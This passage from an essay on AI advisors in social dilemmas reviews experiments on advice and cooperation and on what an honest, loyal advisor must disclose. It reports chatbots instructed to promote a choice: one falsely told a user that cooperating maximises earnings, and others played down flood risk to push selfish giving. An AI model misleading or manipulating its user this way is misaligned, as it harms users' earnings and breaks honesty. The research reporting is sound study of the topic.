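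Istrate similarly points out that Kantian players can lose a great deal when they miscoordinate, and expects a proper extension of the idea to all games to involve program equilibrium. In the fishery, a loyal advisor could recommend a matching program on ordinary self-interested grounds. Like those described earlier, the program would fish for 3 hours if the neighbour's program is identical and for 4 hours otherwise.

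### What an advisor must disclose

Suppose a fisher asks how long to fish, and the advisor answers "three hours" because the fisher would want both neighbours to fish that long. Most people would take this to mean that three hours will bring them the most fish. The advisor has to correct that impression by explaining that three hours brings 18 fish if the neighbour does the same, that 4.5 hours would bring 20.25 if the neighbour still fishes for three, and that three hours brings only 13.5 if the neighbour fishes for 4.5.

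In Roemer's model of a market economy, the Kantian rule can mislead a worker about what she would earn by working more. The state taxes wages at a flat rate and divides the money equally. Suppose the tax is 50% and a worker considers an extra hour at $20. If she alone works it, she keeps $10 and gets back a tiny fraction of a cent from the shared taxes. If everyone works an extra hour at the same wage, she keeps $10 and gets back another $10. A Kantian worker therefore treats the hour as worth $20. If all workers do this, taxes no longer discourage work, and a society can redistribute as much as it likes without reducing what it produces. But an advisor who told her that the hour would earn her $20 would be lying, unless her decision caused everyone else to work longer too.

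The advisor should also give its evidence that others will cooperate and explain what it has counted as the same action, since a different measure could lead it to recommend a different division. If it relies on a link between the two sides' choices, it should say how strong it thinks the link is and what would happen without one. After hearing all this, a principal may still choose three hours because it wants to do its part, and the advisor would then be acting loyally by helping it do so.

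An advisor to the whole fishing community doesn't need to give this warning about self-sacrifice, because three hours each is the best plan for a group that wants to share its catch equally and can hold its members to the plan. Roemer suggests something like this for his workers, whose unions could agree on working hours for them. An advisor to the union can recommend the Kantian hours as the union's best choice, but an advisor to one worker has to mention what that worker would gain by working different hours.

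## What experiments show about advice and communication

A player who is told exactly what defecting would earn may still choose to cooperate. Economists and psychologists have studied how people respond to talk and advice by having them play social dilemmas for real money.

### Talk between the players

Players cooperate more when they can talk, even if nobody can enforce what they say. In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), David Sally combined decades of experiments and found that cooperation was roughly 40 percentage points higher when players could talk. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) also found a large effect, which was stronger for face-to-face discussion than for written messages. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that Balliet found no clear difference between talking once before the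 game and talking throughout it.

This is surprising in a game played once, where a selfish player gains by breaking a promise.

One explanation is that people dislike breaking promises, like the boards described earlier that would keep their word even when doing so hurt them. Anwar and Georgalos cite early work by Robyn Dawes and colleagues in which group discussion sharply reduced defection, largely because people made commitments and kept them.

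Talk can also change what people expect. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), participants in groups of four each had 20 tokens, and every token given to the group returned 0.4 to each member. When nobody was allowed to use AI, 73% of participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more, and 12% gave nothing whatever the others did. Conditional cooperators have a good reason to give when someone convincingly promises to give if they do.

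A third explanation is group identity. Dawes and his colleagues found that discussion made people more generous when the benefits went to the group they had talked with, but not when the benefits went to a different group. This result also fits the first explanation, since people make their promises to the group they talk with.

All three explanations suggest that many players care about more than the money, which a loyal advisor would have to take into account.

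In repeated games, cooperation can already be an equilibrium, so talk only has to help players agree on it. Anwar and Georgalos report that letting pairs of people chat before a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised cooperation by 53 percentage points in Dvorak and Fehrler (2024). In such a game, "we'll both earn more if we keep cooperating" may be true advice for each player separately.

### Advice to a successor

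In experiments by the economists Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher, each player leaves the game after a turn and writes advice for the stranger who takes over. Advisors earn a share of their successor's earnings, so they have a good reason to be loyal, but they know only what they saw in their own game.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness in Games* (2006), Schotter and Sopher used the same kind of money-sending game as James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues. Advice made senders send less, but it made recipients return more. One might expect a loyal advisor who distrusts strangers to urge senders to be cautious. The effect on recipients is harder to explain as the result of loyal advice, because a recipient who cares only about money should keep everything.

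In *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice* (2006), Ananish Chaudhuri, Sara Graziano and Pushkar Maitra had players in a public goods game leave advice for their successors. In one version, players read only their own predecessor's advice. In another, everyone in the group received all the advice. In a third, the experimenter also read the advice aloud, making it common knowledge. Contributions were highest in this third version.

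Reading advice aloud should change nothing for selfish players who already understand the payoffs, just as the joint press conference changed nothing for the two firms. But it can affect conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to. If they hear someone urge the whole group to give, and know that everyone else heard it too, they can expect the others to give more.

Reading the advice aloud also changes what a loyal advisor should write. An advisor who wants one successor to earn as much as possible should privately recommend giving little, at least near the end of the game. But if the whole group will hear the message, the advisor can help that successor by urging everyone to give. The argument for racing assumed that B's choice does not depend on the advice A receives, which is false when the advice is public. Public advice may also not be candid, since the same advisor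 would privately recommend something else.

### Chatbots that promote one choice

In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) tested AI advice in a prisoner's dilemma that 500 Americans each played once against another person. If both players cooperated, each earned 5 points, and if both defected, each earned 2. If only one defected, that player earned 7 and the other earned 1. Each point was worth £0.10.

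Of the 500 participants, 400 could first spend four minutes talking with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to promote cooperation to some participants and defection to others. Both players in a pair had access to the same chatbot. Some knew which choice it was promoting to each of them, while others knew only that the other player also had access to it.

When one participant asked what to choose, the defecting chatbot recommended B, because "it typically offers a beneficial outcome regardless of the scenario". This is a loose but correct statement of dominance, since defecting earns 2 points more if the other player cooperates and 1 point more if the other defects, as in the running example.

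The cooperative chatbot told another participant that choosing A "ensures they maximize their potential earnings". This is false, because the most anyone can earn is 7, and only a defector can earn it. The chatbot could truthfully have said that both players would do better if both cooperated than if both defected, but it attributed that benefit to one player's choice alone.

Aharon and colleagues expected the chatbot to influence only participants who didn't know about its bias. Among those participants, the chatbot that promoted defection reduced cooperation, but the one that promoted cooperation did not clearly raise it. Participants who knew about the bias also shifted toward the choice their chatbot promoted. In both groups, the chatbot changed what people expected the other player to do.

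These participants may have followed advice they knew to be biased, or they may have cooperated because they expected the other player to. They knew that the other player was hearing the same recommendation. A conditional cooperator who expects a chatbot to persuade the other player to cooperate has a reason to cooperate too, even without believing the advice. An experiment that gave a chatbot to only one player in each pair could separate these explanations.

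Other evidence suggests that disclosing that an AI wrote the advice offers little protection. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people could earn more by lying about the roll of a die. AI advice that encouraged dishonesty raised the average report from 3.98 to about 4.6, whether or not people knew its source. Here too the advice was correct about the money, since a higher report paid more.

The defecting chatbot's advice was correct for each player, but a pair could lose points if both followed it. Aharon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same payoffs in which 50.6% of people cooperated. At that rate, a player could expect about 4.5 points from defecting and 3.0 from cooperating, so a player who alone took the advice would gain about 1.5 points. The average player earned about 3.8 points, but if everyone had taken the advice, everyone would have earned 2.

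### Persuasion to give more or less

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, by Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), 1,283 people played five rounds of a game about preventing a flood, usually in groups of five. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to give. If the group gave at least 6 tokens per player, everyone kept the rest. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost the tokens they had kept that round. Each token kept was worth $0.05.

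This game has no dominant strategy. If the other four give 24 tokens between them, a player who gives 6 keeps 4 for certain, while one who gives nothing has a 20% chance of keeping 10, or 2 on average. But if the others give 30, giving anything is a waste, and if they give fewer than 22, filling the gap costs more than it is worth. So a loyal advisor would have to estimate what the others will give.

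Møller and colleagues instructed some AI assistants to get players to give more and others to get them to give less, so the assistants weren't loyal advisors. Players first chose a contribution, then talked with an assistant for at least 30 seconds, then made a final choice. Everyone in a group had the same kind of assistant. Some assistants also tailored their arguments to the player's answers in an earlier test of preferences for dividing money with others. Other groups had no assistant, or saw a short fixed message in favour of giving.

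| What players had | Average tokens given | Rounds out of 5 that met the target | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message or assistant | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative assistant | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative assistant, tailored | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish assistant | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish assistant, tailored | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

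The cooperative assistants raised contributions, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. The selfish assistants had a larger effect, which lasted through all five rounds. Møller and colleagues warn that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation.

That may be true, but two features of the experiment could also explain the difference. Groups without an assistant already gave slightly more than the 6 tokens per player they needed, so there was little to gain from giving more and a lot to lose from giving less. Players who noticed that their group had exceeded the target had a sensible reason to cut back. The selfish assistants also suggested larger changes, typically giving 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative ones typically suggested giving about 1 token more.

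The selfish assistants also gave poor advice to selfish people. They were instructed to play down the risk of a flood and, for some players, to present every token given as money lost. If a group is about to give exactly 30 tokens and one player follows the advice to give 4 instead of 6, that player's expected reward falls from 4 tokens to 1.2. Groups with selfish assistants earned 21–28% less than groups with no assistants. This result doesn't show how much a player would have lost by being the only one to follow the advice, because everyone in the group heard it. But an advisor trying to increase its user's earnings would often have recommended meeting the target.

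### Human advice and AI advice

Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that advice from earlier players and advice from generative AI both made people more cooperative or generous, though human advice did so more. Human advice raised the probability of choosing the cooperative option in a stag hunt by 14%, contributions to a public good by 19% and gifts to a stranger by 8%. The human advice appealed more to norms, while the AI advice concentrated on risk and strategy.

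The instructions in an earlier version, *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2024), show that the same recommendation could be good advice in one game and bad advice in the next. In the stag hunt, choosing Yellow earned a player 50 tokens for certain, while choosing Blue earned 100 if the other player also chose Blue and nothing otherwise. "Choose Blue" was therefore sound advice for anyone who thought the other player was at least 50% likely to choose it too.

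In the public goods game, two players had 100 tokens each, and whatever they gave grew by half before they shared it equally. If both gave everything, each ended with 150. But each token given returned only 0.75 tokens to the giver, so a player who gave everything ended with 25 fewer tokens than if they had kept everything. In the third game, one player decided how much of 100 tokens to give away and had no selfish reason to give any. Advice that increased giving in these last two games was good for a principal only if they cared about fairness or the other player.

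The difference between human and AI advice is less certain. In one version of the experiment, participants chose which kind of advice to read, and those who chose human advice may have been more cooperative to begin with.

### Advice as an excuse

Advice can also affect how others judge a selfish choice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) asked people to choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Some first read advice favouring one option, written by a person or by GPT-4. Another 633 people then learned what the decision-makers had chosen and what kind of advice they had received. These people could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost 3 points for each point spent.

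Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 if the decision-maker had received selfish advice and 6.12 if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. The punishment did not depend on whether a person or an AI had written the advice, although evaluators held decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI.

A firm that races on its advisor's recommendation might therefore face slightly less anger than one that races on its own initiative. But in the experiment, having selfish rather than generous advice changed decision-makers' earnings by only about 5 points, while the selfish choice earned them 40 points more. A loyal advisor would have recommended the selfish option to anyone who cared only about points, whatever the evaluators thought of the advice. The experiment involved a gift to a charity, so it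 doesn't show how a rival who had lost money would react.

### When other people may have an advisor

People may change their behaviour merely because others might be using AI. Atella-Suri and Kube told some of their 241 participants that nobody in their group could use AI. A second set couldn't use it themselves but knew that some members of their group might. The rest could use it and knew that others might too.

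After the public goods game, participants played a weakest-link game, in which each person divided 20 hours between a private project and a shared one. Each hour on the private project earned 1 coin. The shared project paid every member 1.6 coins for each hour contributed by whoever contributed least.

| Who may use AI | Average tokens given in the public goods game | Average hours given in the weakest-link game |
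|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.53 | 12.62 |
| Possibly others, but not the player | 7.39 | 10.40 |
| The player and possibly others | 7.06 | 10.84 |

Participants who thought others might use AI gave 22% fewer tokens than those who knew nobody could. They also felt less close to the other members and thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. The evidence is modest because the difference in tokens is only just statistically significant. Being allowed to use AI themselves seems to have added little to the effect. However, Atella-Suri and Kube let participants decide whether and how to use it, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of any particular advice.

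To see what advice people might get, the researchers put both games to two AI models 100 times each. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast did so only 43 times, and recommended giving all 20 tokens 54 times. ChatGPT's usual answer was better for a player who cared only about money, since giving all 20 tokens returns only 8 to that player. In 10 of its answers, Gemini stated the conflict between what was best for the player and what was best for the group, which a truthful advisor should explain.

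The weakest-link game has no single right answer. ChatGPT recommended giving no hours 81 times, and Gemini recommended giving all 20 hours 95 times. If all four members give 20 hours, each earns 32 coins, compared with 20 if nobody gives any. But a member who gives 20 hours while someone else gives none earns nothing. If each of the others gives either 0 or 20 hours, giving 20 earns more on average than giving 0 only if the chance that all three give 20 is above 62.5%.

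If everyone in the group asks Gemini and follows its recommendation, the chance that the other three all give 20 hours is about 86%, so the recommendation is correct. If everyone does the same with ChatGPT, that chance is close to zero, and ChatGPT's usual recommendation is correct. Each model gives good advice to people whose partners use the same model, so a loyal advisor in this game would need to know which advisors the others have.

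In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot to only one of the two players. They analysed 188 participants in a prisoner's dilemma and 296 in a trust game. The chatbot did not significantly change cooperation, but players without it saw those who had it as more competitive and less warm. An advisor may therefore make others more suspicious of its client even if it does not change the client's choice.

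### Talking with an AI partner

Cooperation rises sharply when the AI is the other player and people can talk to it. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 students play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Most knowingly played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each round, a player earned 37 points for defecting alone, 30 for joint cooperation, 17 for joint defection and nothing for cooperating alone. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

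Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat with the AI. One conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it only to 85%. Participants who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the AI, though this difference was no longer clear in the last three games.

A loyal advisor would have recommended cooperating, just as the AI partner did. Against a partner who follows grim trigger, a player can expect 150 points from always cooperating and 105 from always defecting. GPT-5.2 began almost every game by cooperating, even when nobody could talk to it, and it usually behaved like tit for tat. About 40% of participants who couldn't chat still seemed to follow a strategy of always defecting, which lost them money. When people could chat, the conversation helped them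 see that their partner would cooperate, and this strategy virtually disappeared.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the students who couldn't chat with the AI came from a different university from those who could. But the universities drew on similar groups of students, and a difference of 35 percentage points is probably too large to come from the difference in university alone.

People who chatted before every round may have trusted the AI too much. The researchers estimated that 40% of them cooperated with it unconditionally, compared with 15% of those who had a human partner. Cooperation broke down in so few games, however, that it is hard to tell which people would never retaliate and which simply had no reason to. Participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats of punishment only about half the time. An AI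 less cooperative than GPT-5.2 might be able to exploit this.

An AI's behavior may matter more for cooperation than whether people know it is an AI. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), groups of three people and one bot played public goods games. The group members' behavior predicted how much people cooperated, but whether people thought the fourth member was a human or an AI did not.

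### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given every player in a social dilemma an accurate advisor that served only that player. The experiment by Aharon and colleagues came closest, with a chatbot that recommended defection to both players, which was correct advice for anyone who cared only about points. But the chatbot would have recommended defection even if cooperation had earned more points, and it wasn't instructed to find out what its user wanted. Zhu and colleagues offered AI help to all three players in their negotiations, but those players could gain from every trade they agreed to, so they didn't face a social dilemma.

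A direct test could use the payoffs from Aharon and colleagues' experiment and give each player a separate advisor. Each advisor would first ask what its player cared about. It would then explain that defecting earns that player more whatever the other does, but that both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. Finally, it would recommend the choice that best fits the player's stated goals. Some other players would get the same facts without a recommendation, and others would get no advice. Researchers could also vary whether players knew about each other's advisors and whether they would meet again.

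About half of people cooperate in this game without advice. If they cooperate because they have misread the payoffs, honest advisors would end most of that cooperation, and average earnings would fall towards 2 points. If they cooperate because they prefer cooperating with someone who cooperates, an advisor who asked about their goals might preserve much of it.
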